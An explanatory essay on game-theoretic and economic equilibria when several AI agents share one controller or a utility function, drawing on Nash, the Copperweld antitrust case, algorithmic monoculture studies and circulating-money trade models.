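# Economic equilibria when one controller directs several AI agents or the agents share a utility function

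## What changes when several agents answer to one controller?

An economic equilibrium is a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Economists use the idea to predict prices, output and who trades with whom. To apply it, they first have to decide who the participants are, and they usually count each buyer and seller as one decision-maker with its own interest. AI systems make that count less certain because a company can run many copies of one system, each with its own account and trades. A market that appears to have a hundred traders may then have only one decision-maker.

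Here, an agent is any person, AI system or firm that buys, sells or produces. A controller is a single actor that chooses the actions of several agents to maximise one objective. The agents it controls form a group, and every other agent in the economy is an outsider.

How much this question matters depends partly on how AI develops. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, describes AI agents that might shop on a person's behalf, produce and sell things, or bargain with other agents. Its example instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, doesn't specify how many agents carry it out. Hadfield and Koh also give a reason to expect large groups. Economists have long explained the limited size of firms by the difficulty of coordinating people, who pass on information slowly and mostly dislike work. AI agents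 can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can in principle build them with no wish to shirk. If Hadfield and Koh are right, it becomes easy to put many agents under one controller.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

The standard definition of equilibrium comes from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). Each player in a game has a set of pure strategies, which are the courses of action open to it, and a payoff function, which gives it a number for every combination of the players' strategies. The number represents utility, meaning whatever the player wants more of, which for a firm is usually profit. A player may also randomise among its pure strategies, which Nash called a mixed strategy. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by changing only its own strategy.

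Suppose two AI agents, A and B, sell the same service, and each charges either a high or a low price. Each cell shows A's profit first and B's second. The numbers are invented.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A charges low** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B charges the high price, A earns 6 by matching it and 8 by undercutting. If B charges the low price, A earns 1 by charging the high price and 3 by matching B. A earns more with the low price either way, and so does B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge the low price, although each would earn twice as much if both charged the high price. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise, but he did not claim that the equilibrium is good for anyone.

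Nash's theory of non-cooperative games assumes the "absence of coalitions", meaning that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. Two agents under one controller violate this assumption if the analyst models each as a separate player. Modeling the controller as the player, with the agents carrying out its choices, avoids the problem.

### Two agents, one player

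Suppose one company owns both A and B and sets both prices. The profits in the table stay the same, but there is now a single player, whose strategy is a pair of prices and whose payoff is the sum of the two profits. It can change both prices in one move. The total profit is 12 if both prices are high, 9 if only one is high, and 6 if both are low, so the company sets both high. The additional profit comes from customers, whose payoffs are not in the table.

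Joint control removes the incentive to undercut here. If both prices are high and A cuts its own, A gains 2 but B loses 5, so the company loses 3 overall. Economists say that the controller internalises the harm one member of the group does to another. Joint control also lets the company raise both prices from low to high at once. A Nash equilibrium between separate agents doesn't have to withstand that move, because it only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.

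In the pricing table these effects work in the same direction, so they are hard to tell apart. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contains a game in which only the added move matters. Two agents each choose action 0 or action 1. They always receive the same payoff, which is 0 if both choose 0, a positive amount K if both choose 1, and a penalty of −P if their choices differ, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Both choosing 0 is still an equilibrium, because if one agent switches to 1 alone, both receive the penalty. A controller can switch both agents to 1 together and collect K. The loss from staying at 0 is K, which can be arbitrarily large.

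With an outsider C in the market, the conditions for equilibrium look like this. Write a, b and c for the actions of A, B and C, and u for each agent's payoff. Under separate control, A must be unable to raise u_A by changing a, B must be unable to raise u_B by changing b, and C must be unable to raise u_C by changing c. When A and B answer to one controller, a single condition replaces the two that concerned them:

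u_A(a, b, c) + u_B(a, b, c) ≥ u_A(a′, b′, c) + u_B(a′, b′, c) for every pair of actions (a′, b′).

C's condition does not change. The three-agent game becomes a finite two-player game, so Nash's existence theorem still guarantees an equilibrium. But the old equilibria may not remain equilibria, and new ones can appear. In the pricing example, the one equilibrium under separate control disappears and a different cell replaces it. The controller's options also grow quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each give it 1,024 joint strategies.

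Adding up the agents' payoffs assumes that they are comparable. This assumption is harmless when one owner receives all the profits, but less so when the agents act for different people, because a unit of utility for one person may not be equivalent to a unit for another. Nash objected to theories of cooperation that took such comparisons for granted.

He also analysed a simplified three-player poker game. He used it for another purpose, but it shows how much the number of players matters. The game has a single equilibrium, in which the first player loses 0.147 on average, the second loses 0.096 and the third wins 0.243. If one person plays the first two seats, that person can keep the old strategies, against which the third player can win at most 0.243 on average. The two seats together therefore never need to lose more than before, and a combined strategy may lose less. This guarantee holds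 because poker is zero-sum, so the third player's winnings equal the other two seats' combined losses. In a market the total gain is not fixed, so a controller has no such guarantee and has to consider how outsiders will respond to its new behaviour.

### Four situations that can look the same

At least four arrangements would lead the two sellers to both charge the high price, and an observer who sees only the prices could not tell which one is in place. The arrangements differ in what keeps the prices up.

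If a single company controls all the agents, as above, nothing has to hold the prices in place, since the company would only be undercutting itself. American competition law takes much the same view of firms. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984), a maker of steel tubing had accused a rival and the parent company that wholly owned it of conspiring to keep it out of the market. A jury agreed, but the Court reversed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade between separate entities. The majority reasoned that the parent and subsidiary shared one interest, like a team of horses under "a single driver", and so could not conspire with each other.

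The majority conceded that the result leaves a gap. A single firm with the combined market power of two can restrain trade exactly as much as the two could by agreement, yet Section 1 does not cover it. Other provisions cover the original acquisition and outright monopolisation. Three dissenting justices accepted that affiliates seldom compete with each other, but thought it wrong to exempt conduct whose purpose was to shut out a rival. The game-theoretic analysis supports the majority in treating the affiliates as one player. It does not address the dissent's concern about harm, because the table includes no payoff for customers.

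The ruling covers only wholly owned subsidiaries, and the majority relied on the parent's power to take full control at any moment. With AI agents, that power is partly an idealisation. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers' training methods leave these systems' goals opaque, so a company may own a hundred agents and still be unsure what they are optimising. The company is a controller in the strict sense only if its agents do what it chooses.

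The high prices could also come from shared utility, where A and B decide separately but each counts the other's profit as well as its own. If both count it in full, each values every cell at the sum of the two profits. Starting from two low prices, A gains by raising its price (9 instead of 6), and B then gains by following (12 instead of 9). In this table, shared utility leads to the same prices as a controller would. It can fail in the game with the penalty, where the agents already want the same thing and may still stay at 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* states the general result for agents with a common payoff who act on partial information. The best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change by one agent that raised its own payoff would raise everyone's, but worse equilibria can also exist. The Supreme Court did not need to separate common interest from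 common control, because a parent company has both, but AI agents can have one without the other.

Some arrangements fall between independent decisions and central control. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) study agents with a common objective, where any group of up to k agents can change their actions together. The value of k sets the degree of joint decision-making, from each agent deciding alone when k is 1 to what amounts to central control when k is the total number of agents. The paper derives bounds on how far the resulting equilibria can fall short of the best outcome.

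A third explanation is collusion, where A and B have different owners and each keeps its own profit. Each is still tempted to undercut the other, so something has to restrain them. Suppose each seller charges the high price until the other cheats, and the low price from then on. Cheating earns 8 instead of 6 once, followed by 3 instead of 6 in every later period. This deters cheating only if a seller values next period's profit at least 40% as much as today's. Collusion fails if sellers are too impatient or cannot see each other's prices, but neither problem affects a single controller. The law is stricter with collusion than with single control because, as the majority in *Copperweld* put it, agreements take away the "independent centers of decisionmaking" on which competition depends. Pricing algorithms complicate this slightly. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory and field studies in which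 independent algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level.

Two agents may also choose the same price because they run on the same model and receive similar instructions, even if they have no common owner, common interest or arrangement. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants earned a reward for any valid answer, some for giving the same answer as another participant of their kind, and some for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

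For comparison, two participants who each drew a letter at random would match about 4% of the time. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy of picking something obscure, but the copies tended to pick the same obscure thing. Telling a model to write a long list and draw from it at random helped. So did raising the randomness of its output, though this made matching harder when matching was the aim. A controller could prevent any match by assigning the letter A to one agent and B to the other. Copies of one model therefore resemble a group under one controller when the best plan is for all of them to do the same thing, but they coordinate much less well when the best plan is to do different things, such as serving different customers or bidding in different auctions.

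### The question that remains open

Most of the economics of AI agents still assumes that agents are controlled separately. The clearest example here is *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, in which Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the Nash equilibria in a model where agents trade with one another using a fixed stock of money. An agent in this model can be a person, an AI system, all the people of a country, or all the AI agents that a technology company owns and controls, which may be treated as one "big" agent.

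That last option is the merger of players described above. It is legitimate, but it omits everything that happens inside the group. A model with a single big agent cannot represent one member transferring money to another, or one member buying from outsiders while another saves. It also cannot be used to compare the group with the same agents acting separately, because the members no longer exist in the model.

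Cai and colleagues include one theorem in which a player controls two agents that face an outsider, but they assume that the two agents never buy from each other and that both spend the same fraction of their money on the outsider. The controller therefore chooses only that fraction. Without these assumptions it would choose four numbers, two for each agent, because each agent could divide its money among itself, the other agent and the outsider. Cai and colleagues say in their conclusion that the paper covers only agents that act autonomously, and they leave two extensions to future work: players who control a set of agents, and collaborating agents whose utilities depend on their joint actions and joint spending. So it remains open which equilibria exist when a controller may set all of its agents' spending freely, and whether agents who share a utility function but decide separately would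 reach the same ones.

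## When do two agents trade if money circulates between them?

In the model of Cai, Lu and colleagues, two agents that each decide for themselves, without a controller, trade less than one might expect. Even if each agent gets 1.9 times as much from a dollar spent on the other as from a dollar spent on itself, neither buys anything from the other in any equilibrium.

The model grew out of the question of whether to buy locally. A town may get more for its money from a distant supplier than from its own shops, but if the supplier buys nothing from the town, the money doesn't come back. In *To AI or not to AI*, Cai, Xu and Xu (2023) worked out how one agent should divide its spending if it cares about the long run and everyone else's spending is fixed. They counted AI services among the distant suppliers. In the 2026 model, every agent chooses how to spend, so the problem becomes a game.

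### How the money moves

Time is divided into episodes, and the total amount of money never changes. In each episode, every agent spends all its money, dividing it among the sellers. The fraction it spends on each seller, called its spending share for that seller, stays the same in every episode. Money spent on another agent belongs to that agent in the next episode. An agent can also spend money on itself, in which case it enjoys something it produced and keeps the money.

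A buyer's utility per dollar is what it gains from spending one dollar on a given seller. The 2026 model combines the seller's price and the usefulness of its product in this one number, whereas Cai and colleagues listed them separately in 2023. With two agents, there are four such numbers.

| | Spent on A | Spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| **A gains per dollar** | a | b |
| **B gains per dollar** | c | d |

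Suppose that in each episode A spends a share p of its money on B, and B spends a share q of its money on A. A's holdings stop changing when the money it spends equals the money it receives. If x is A's long-run share of all the money, then px = q(1 − x), so x = q/(p + q). For example, if A spends 20% of its money and B spends 40%, A ends up with two-thirds of the total. The starting amounts do not matter, as long as at least one of the two buys from the other.

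When both agents spend all their money on each other, they swap holdings in every episode, so the holdings never settle unless they start out equal. Each agent's long-run share is therefore an average over time, which is one half. Brânzei, Devanur and Rabani (2019), in *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies*, describe the same alternation in a market with prices and show that it disappears if every agent saves a fixed fraction of its money each round.

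An agent's payoff is its long-run money share multiplied by the average utility it gets per dollar spent:

V(A) = q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

V(B) = p[qc + (1 − q)d] / (p + q)

If b is larger than a, raising p has two opposite effects on A. Each of its dollars buys more, but A has fewer dollars to spend because more of them are with B. The slope of V(A) with respect to p shows which effect is larger:

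q[q(b − a) − a] / (p + q)²

The slope is positive only if q is greater than a/(b − a). Since p does not appear inside the square brackets, A does best to spend everything on B if q is above this threshold and nothing if q is below it. At the threshold, A gets the same payoff, a, however much it spends on B.

### Why the other agent must be twice as good

B can spend at most all of its money on A, so q is at most 1. Even when q is 1, A wants to buy from B only if b is at least 2a. By the same reasoning, B wants to buy from A only if c is at least 2d. Trade therefore requires that each agent get at least twice as much from a dollar spent on the other as from a dollar spent on itself (the doubling rule).

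If B spends everything on A and A spends everything on itself, A soon holds all the money and gains a from every dollar. If A buys from B instead, it holds only half the money on average but gains b from each dollar. So A does at least as well by buying from B only if b is at least twice a.

The requirement is stricter when B spends a smaller share of its money on A. A needs b to be at least three times a if B spends half its money on A, and at least eleven times a if B spends a tenth.

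The same reasoning can lead an agent to avoid the best seller when there are several. Cai, Lu and colleagues give an example with one buyer and two sellers, in which the sellers' spending is fixed. The strong seller provides 9.8 units of utility per dollar and spends 1% of its money on the buyer. The weak seller provides 1 unit per dollar and spends 50% of its money on the buyer. If the buyer spends everything on the strong seller, its long-run money share is about 2.8% and its payoff about 0.271. If it spends everything on the weak seller, its share is about 27.4% and its payoff about 0.274. The strong seller's nearly tenfold advantage in quality just fails to make up for the money that doesn't return, though at 10 units per dollar it would be the better choice.

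### All the equilibria with two agents

Cai, Lu and colleagues find every equilibrium of the two-agent game. The table below gives the conditions that the payoff formulas imply, assuming all four utilities are positive.

| Outcome | Spending shares | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | p = 0, q = 0 | None, always an equilibrium |
| Partial trade | p = d/(c − d), q = a/(b − a) | b > 2a and c > 2d |
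| Full trade | p = 1, q = 1 | b ≥ 2a and c ≥ 2d |
| Only A spends everything on the other | p = 1, q from a/(b − a) up to but not including 1 | c = 2d and b > 2a |
| Only B spends everything on the other | q = 1, p from d/(c − d) up to but not including 1 | b = 2a and c > 2d |

Not trading is always an equilibrium. If B spends nothing on A, any share that A spends on B drains A's money until none is left, so A is better off spending nothing too. For the same reason, there is no equilibrium in which only one agent buys.

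At partial trade, each agent's spending puts the other exactly at its threshold. Both are then indifferent between all their options, so neither has a reason to change. The last two rows are boundary cases in which one agent gains exactly twice as much from the other as from itself. When the other spends everything on it, that agent is indifferent, so it may choose any share large enough to keep the other buying.

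The 2026 paper contains two slips in these boundary cases, neither of which affects the main results. Proposition 4, on the case where only B spends everything on the other, gives the condition as a = 2b, but it should be b = 2a. With a = 2b, agent A would get half as much from B as from itself and would never buy. In the summary table, an inequality for the case where only A spends everything on the other is reversed, so a(q + 1)/q appears as the maximum value of b instead of the minimum.

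### An example with equal agents

Suppose a = d = 1 and b = c = 4, and each agent starts with half the money. Without trade, each agent keeps its half and gains 1 per dollar, so its payoff is 0.5. At partial trade, p and q are both 1/3. Each agent still holds half the money but gains (1/3)(4) + (2/3)(1) = 2 per dollar, so its payoff is 1. At full trade, each agent gains 4 per dollar, so its payoff is 2.

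Both agents prefer full trade, even if one starts out much richer. An agent that begins with 90% of the money gets 0.9 without trade and 2 at full trade. But neither agent can move from no trade to full trade alone, because the first to start buying would lose its money. They have to start together, as the players did in the game with the penalty for mismatched choices.

Small purchases do not get trade started either. If both agents spend 20% of their money on each other, each gets 0.8 rather than 0.5. But either agent could then stop buying, collect all the money in the economy and get 1. Buying more becomes the better choice only once both shares exceed 1/3.

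Partial trade is therefore fragile. If B raises q from 1/3 to 0.34, A gets about 1.010 by keeping p at 1/3 and about 1.015 by raising it to 1, so its best choice jumps to spending everything on B. B's best response is then to spend everything on A, and the pair arrives at full trade. If q falls to 0.32 instead, A does best to stop buying. B would then lose all its money if it kept buying, so it does best to stop too. Partial trade is a Nash equilibrium, but it is more like a tipping point between the other two equilibria than a state in which an economy would stay.

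When b and c lie between 1 and 2, full trade is better for both agents than no trade, but it isn't an equilibrium. At b = c = 1.5, each agent gets 0.75 with full trade and 0.5 without trade, but either could get 1 by keeping its money while the other continued to buy. The doubling rule is therefore stricter than a requirement that trade benefit both agents, because it also requires that neither can gain by keeping its money.

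### Time, patience and reactions

The doubling rule comes from the model's timing. A dollar that A spends on itself is available again in the next episode, while a dollar spent on B takes at least two episodes to return. In 2023 Cai and colleagues suggested that self-spending may represent trade with a partner outside the model, who spends everything it receives on the same agent. If that partner keeps each dollar for an episode before returning it, the dollar takes as long to return as one spent on B. Then, if B also returns everything, A should buy from B whenever b is greater than a, and the doubling rule disappears. Whether the rule applies to a real economy therefore depends on what self-spending represents.

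Whether the agents trade also depends on patience, because the payoffs count only the long run. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds a discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to the current one. In its example, two people and an AI agent pass around a single unit of money. The first person gains 100 by buying from the AI and only 5 by buying from the second person. But the AI serves itself best and never gives the money back, while the second person does. Buying from the second person every other period is worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total, which exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. With γ at 0.9 the total is about 26, so the first person buys from the AI once and never has money again.

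The same calculation gives a more general version of the doubling rule. If B always returns the money, A gains a/(1 − γ) from spending a dollar on itself forever and b/(1 − γ²) from spending it on B each time A has it. Buying from B is better if b is greater than (1 + γ)a. This threshold is close to 2a for a very patient agent and is 1.5a for an agent with γ = 0.5. An agent that ignores the future (γ = 0) buys from B whenever b is greater than a.

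Fixed spending shares also mean that agents don't react to each other. When A considers keeping its money, it assumes that B will keep buying from it until B has nothing left. Yang and colleagues point out that the spending patterns in the earlier papers "do not depend on the state of wealth allocations". In their own version, an agent's action can depend on who holds the money. The doubling rule still holds for patient agents, even though B can now stop buying in response to A.

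Suppose each agent passes one dollar to the other in every episode, and B will stop for good if A ever refuses. If A refuses, it still receives B's dollar for that episode. It then gains an amount a from the extra dollar in every later episode, but loses the b − a that it was gaining from trade. Refusing is unprofitable only if b − a is at least a, so b must again be at least 2a. Reactions can, however, make partial trade less fragile. If b and c are more than double, the threat to stop buying can keep trade at an intermediate level, and a small change by one agent need not send the other to an extreme.

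### Prices and the amount of money

The assumption that an agent needs money even to work for itself is strange. Yang and colleagues make it explicit in their example, where an agent without money can neither buy from others nor do the job itself. This may describe an AI system that has to pay for its computing power, but a person with no money can still cook a meal. If A could produce for itself without spending money, money would be useful to it only for buying from B. A would then spend its money on B for any gain, however small, provided that working for B did not take time away from working for itself.

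An agent that keeps its money can also end up with almost all the money. If B spends a third of its money on A in each episode and A spends nothing on B, B has less than 2% of its starting money after ten episodes. A keeps benefiting from the money it collects, because the last dollar it spends on itself is worth as much as the first. If each extra dollar were worth less to A as it became richer, keeping all the money would be less attractive, and B would not need to be twice as good. In 2023, Cai and colleagues listed utility that is not proportional to spending, competitive pricing and a changing amount of money as possible extensions.

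In a market with prices, the quantity of goods for sale limits what money can buy. In the economy that Brânzei and colleagues study, each agent brings one unit of its own good to market every day, buyers bid money for the goods, and the price of a good is the sum of the bids on it. An agent that bid all the money in the economy on its own good would get only one unit of it. At a market equilibrium, all goods are sold and every agent buys the best bundle it can afford with the money from selling its own good.

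If two agents in such a market each value their own good at 1 and the other's at 1.5, they swap goods at equal prices, and each gets 1.5 instead of 1. In the circulating-money model, agents with these valuations do not trade.

A market equilibrium differs in more than its prices, because agents there take prices as given and do not try to influence them. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) studies traders who do try to influence prices. Each side of the market holds a different good, and the price depends on how much each side offers. No trade is always an equilibrium there too. An equilibrium with trade requires at least two agents offering each good, because a lone seller gets everything the other side offers, however little it supplies, and so keeps reducing its offer. With one agent on each side, even a hundredfold gain would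 not produce trade. The no-trade equilibrium therefore occurs in quite different models of strategic trade, while the exact factor of two is specific to this section's model.

If prices are fixed and the total amount of money doubled, every agent would spend twice as much at the same utility per dollar, so every payoff would double. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, analyse an economy where the price of a job is also fixed but agents can refuse to work. They describe a babysitting co-operative on Capitol Hill whose members paid each other in coupons. When many members began saving coupons, they went out less, which left fewer chances to earn coupons and led others to save too. The co-operative issued more coupons, which revived the exchange, but eventually there were so many that most couples felt rich and few wanted to babysit.

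In the model of Kash and colleagues, agents who hoard money for its own sake also have about the same effect as removing it from circulation. The operator can compensate by issuing more, but if it issues too much, nobody is willing to work. In the circulating-money model, a single issue of new money would not keep B in the market if A only buys from itself. B would keep sending A a fixed share of its money, so the new money would end up with A as well. Only a continuing supply could keep B in the market, and Cai, Lu and colleagues leave growth in the money supply to future work.

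## What happens in that model when two agents come under one controller?

Cai, Lu and colleagues address joint control only in the fifth theorem of their 2026 paper. It has three agents, an outsider and two others whose controller wants to maximise their combined utility. To match the letters of the two-agent game, the outsider is called A here and the two members of the group are called B1 and B2. A gains a from a dollar spent on itself and b from a dollar spent on either member. Each member gains c from a dollar spent on A, d from a dollar spent on itself, and nothing from a dollar spent on the other member.

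The theorem also assumes that the members never buy from each other and that both spend the same share of their money on A. It then gives the following equilibrium:

- A spends d/[2(c − d)] of its money on B1, the same on B2, and the rest on itself.
- B1 and B2 each spend a/(b − a) of their money on A and the rest on themselves.

### A pair that behaves like one agent

These are the partial-trade shares from the two-agent game, with A's purchases split in half. They carry over because the three-agent problem reduces to that game. Suppose A spends a share p of its money on the pair in total, and each member spends a share q of its money on A. If x is A's long-run money share, the pair holds 1 − x, so the equation px = q(1 − x) still holds. The pair also gains the same amount per dollar, qc + (1 − q)d, whichever member holds the money.

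The theorem leaves out some conditions. An agent can't spend more money than it has, so the shares make sense only if b is at least 2a and c is at least 2d. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, for example, each member would have to spend twice its money on A. The theorem also describes only one of the equilibria. It is always an equilibrium of this game for no one to trade, and full trade is also an equilibrium under the same two conditions.

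Both A and the pair do worse in the partial-trade equilibrium than at full trade. With a = d = 1, b = 4 and c = 3, for example, A spends a quarter of its money on each member of the pair, and each member spends a third of its money on A. A holds 40% of the money and the pair holds 60%, and A and the pair each get a payoff of 1. At full trade, A would get 2 and the pair 1.5. For any parameter values, the pair gets d at partial trade and c/2 at full trade.

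Partial trade is also as fragile as it was with a single B, because the controller loses nothing by raising q to 1, which leads to full trade.

The theorem's two restrictions on the members' spending cost the controller nothing here, as counting dollars shows. In each episode A pays px to the pair, and in the long run the pair must pay the same amount back. Those dollars bring the pair c each. The rest of the pair's money brings at most d per dollar. If the members buy only from A and themselves, the pair's payoff is

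V(pair) = d + x[p(c − d) − d]

The members' individual spending shares matter only through their effect on x. If the square bracket is positive, the controller wants x as large as possible, so it has both members spend everything on A. If the bracket is negative, it has both members keep everything. It gains nothing by giving them different shares. Purchases between them don't help either, because a dollar that a member spends on itself also stays in the group and brings d instead of zero.

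### Why a controller can trade where separate agents cannot

The 2026 paper does not cover what B1 and B2 would do if each decided for itself. The comparisons below use its assumptions but do not appear in it.

Suppose the group has n members. A divides its money equally among them, and each member spends everything on A. A then holds half the money on average, each member holds 1/(2n), and each member's payoff is c/(2n). If one member changes its spending share to q while everyone else carries on, its payoff becomes

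V(member) = [q(c − d) + d] / [(2n − 1)q + 1]

This equals c/(2n) when q is 1 and d when q is 0, and it changes steadily between them. Under separate control, full trade is therefore an equilibrium only if c is at least 2 × n × d. Under one controller, c need only be at least 2d, however many members there are. A's condition, that b be at least 2a, is the same in both cases.

The factor n comes from the losses that one member's hoarding causes the others. A member that keeps its money eventually collects all the money in the economy, because the others go on spending theirs on A and A passes on part of it. With d = 1, c = 3 and two members, each gets 0.75 at full trade. B1 can raise its payoff to 1 by hoarding, but B2's payoff then falls from 0.75 to zero. A separate B1 ignores that loss, but a controller keeps both members trading because hoarding would cut the pair's total from 1.5 to 1.

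A cannot restore full trade by dividing its money unevenly. A member that receives a share w of A's spending will trade only if c is at least 2d/w, and at least one member must receive a share of 1/n or less. Trading at lower levels does not help either, because adding up the members' conditions shows that c must be at least 2dn in any equilibrium where all of them trade with A.

But A can trade with one member and leave out the other. The payoffs below use the same numbers as before (a = d = 1, b = 4, c = 3) and assume each agent starts with a third of the money.

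| Outcome | A | B1 | B2 | Equilibrium under separate control? | Equilibrium under one controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members in full trade with A | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Only B1 in full trade with A | 1.33 | 1 | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| No trade | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, B2 cannot take part under separate control, because A buys nothing from it and any money B2 spent on A would go to B1. It doesn't matter to a controller which member ends up with the money, so it would have B2 spend its savings on A, raising the pair's total from 1.33 to 1.5.

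Joint control can therefore benefit both sides. In the best equilibrium with separate members, A gets 1.33 and the pair gets 1.33 in total. Under a controller, A can get 2 and the pair 1.5. Joint control does not guarantee this improvement, because not trading is still an equilibrium and neither side can leave it on its own.

The gap between the two thresholds grows quickly with the size of the group. With ten separate members, c must be at least 20 times d, and with a hundred it must be at least 200 times d. These figures assume that agents care only about the long run. With a discount factor γ, the condition for separate members becomes

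c ≥ n(1 + γ)d / [n(1 − γ²) + γ²]

With γ at 0.9, this threshold is about 3.2d for two members, 7.0d for ten and 9.6d for a hundred. It never exceeds 10d, because when c is 10d a member would buy from A even if it never got the dollar back. A controller with the same γ needs c to be at least 1.9d. Joint control still makes trade easier, but for large groups the effect is much smaller than the long-run formula suggests.

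### When the members can buy from each other

So far B1 and B2 have had nothing to sell each other, which would be odd for a company whose agents do different jobs. Suppose instead that a member gains s from a dollar spent on the other. If s is below d, nothing changes for the controller. If s is above d, the controller can have B1 and B2 spend everything on each other. Every dollar the pair holds then brings s in each episode and never leaves the group. The pair's best alternative to buying from A is now worth s per dollar, so s takes the place of d:

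V(pair) = s + x[p(c − s) − s]

Even if A spends all its money on the pair (p = 1), the controller will buy from A only if c is at least 2s, which is the doubling rule applied to the group as a whole.

When the members decide separately, full trade with A can be an equilibrium. Take a = d = 1, b = 4, c = 5 and s = 3. In full trade, A gets 2 and each member gets 1.25. If B1 kept its money instead, it would get 1. If B1 spent everything on B2, its dollars would still leave the pair, because B2 passes all its money on to A, and they would take longer to come back. B1 would then hold only a fifth of the money and get 0.6. No mixture of these options beats the best of them, so B1 keeps buying from A, and so does B2. A also keeps trading, since it would get only 1 by keeping its money.

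Under one controller it is not. If A spends everything on the pair, the controller gets 2.5 by buying from A, but if it has the members buy from each other, it collects all the money and gets 3. That would leave A with nothing, so A does best to stop buying from the pair. Since 5 is less than 2 × 3, the same reasoning rules out trade with A at any level. The table again assumes that each agent starts with a third of the money.

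| Outcome | A | B1 and B2 together | Equilibrium under separate control? | Equilibrium under one controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members in full trade with A | 2 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Only B1 in full trade with A | 1.33 | 2 | Yes | No |
| B1 and B2 trade only with each other | 0.33 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| No trade | 0.33 | 0.67 | Yes | No |

Compared with the first row, joint control lowers A's payoff by five-sixths and the pair's by a fifth, even though the controller makes the best choice available to it at every point.

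The size of the loss depends on who starts with the money. Once the pair and A stop trading, each side keeps the money it had. The pair then gets 3 times its starting share of the money. If that share is above five-sixths, the pair gets more than the 2.5 it would get from full trade, and only A loses.

Whether joint control helps or hinders full trade depends on how s compares with nd. Full trade requires c to be at least 2nd when the members are separate and, if s is above d, at least 2s when one controller directs them. With two members, joint control makes full trade harder to sustain if s is greater than 2d, which is also the condition for B1 and B2 to be willing to trade with each other without a controller. In a group of ten with d = 1 and s = 3, joint control makes full trade easier, because the minimum c falls from 20 to 6.

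Whether joint control raises the total payoff also depends on which equilibrium one expects under separate control. Research on congestion games, in which players choose routes through a network and slow each other down, often compares worst cases. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) describes the price of collusion, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium after players form coalitions divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without them. In the example above, comparing worst cases favours joint control, because the worst equilibrium for separate members is no trade, with a total payoff of 1, and the controller's only equilibrium gives 2.33. But if separate members would have reached full trade, the controller reduces the total from 4.5 to 2.33. Coalitions can make their own members worse off outside the money model too. The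 same paper cites examples, and economists have found the same effect in mergers between firms.

### Why the controller cannot promise to keep buying

In the example, the controller prefers full trade (2.5) to trade only within the pair (2, from equal starting money), so it would like to promise A that B1 and B2 will keep buying from A. A has no reason to believe this promise, because if A believes it and spends all its money on the pair, the controller gets 3 by breaking the promise and 2.5 by keeping it.

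Separate members are more reliable customers because neither can profitably stop buying from A alone. If both switched to buying from each other together, they would collect all the money and get 1.5 each instead of 1.25. But if B1 switched while B2 kept buying from A, B1 would get only 0.6. Full trade therefore survives as long as the members decide independently, but it would not survive if they could agree on a joint move, even without a controller. In the earlier example with c = 3, by contrast, a lack of coordination prevented full trade.

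A cannot solve the problem by threatening to stop buying for good. As in the two-agent game, the pair would still receive A's payment for the episode in which it refuses to pay, and refusing is worthwhile whenever c is less than 2s. Paying in small instalments does not help a patient controller resist the temptation to refuse, because smaller payments make the trade it would lose proportionally less valuable. For each dollar it keeps, the pair gains 3 in every later episode and gives up 2, the difference between what it gets from A and what it gets internally.

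A less patient controller would be more trustworthy. With a discount factor γ, the controller buys from A when c is at least (1 + γ)s. In the example, this holds if γ is two-thirds or lower. The controller then cares more about getting A's better product now than about having more money later.

An enforceable contract would also work if the pair would lose more by breaking it than the 0.5 per episode it stands to gain. The controller could also let B1 and B2 decide separately, each for its own payoff. This would allow full trade again, but only if A could verify the change and the controller could not undo it. A company that could retake control of its AI agents at any moment, as the parent in *Copperweld* could with its subsidiary, would struggle to convince A that they were independent.

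### What a webmaster would do

Mathematicians studied the controller's side of this problem in work on web pages before the money model existed. A page's PageRank, the measure of popularity that Google developed for its search engine, is the fraction of time an imaginary surfer would spend on the page while clicking links at random. The surfer corresponds to a dollar in the money model, pages to agents, links to spending shares, PageRank to the long-run money share, and a webmaster with several pages to a controller.

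The webmaster's payoff also has the same form as an agent's payoff in the money model. In *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization* (Fercoq, Akian and colleagues, 2010), the webmaster earns a different reward from each link. The total income is the sum, over all pages, of how often the surfer visits a page multiplied by the average reward from leaving it. Unlike in the money model, other sites keep their links whatever the webmaster does, so the problem is to find one player's best choice, not an equilibrium.

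Fercoq and colleagues cite a result by Mathieu and Viennot that a webmaster who can freely set all the links on a site maximizes its PageRank by deleting every link that leads outside. The controller makes the same choice in the example with s = 3, where the members buy only from each other. The site keeps its incoming links after this change, whereas in the economy A stops buying.

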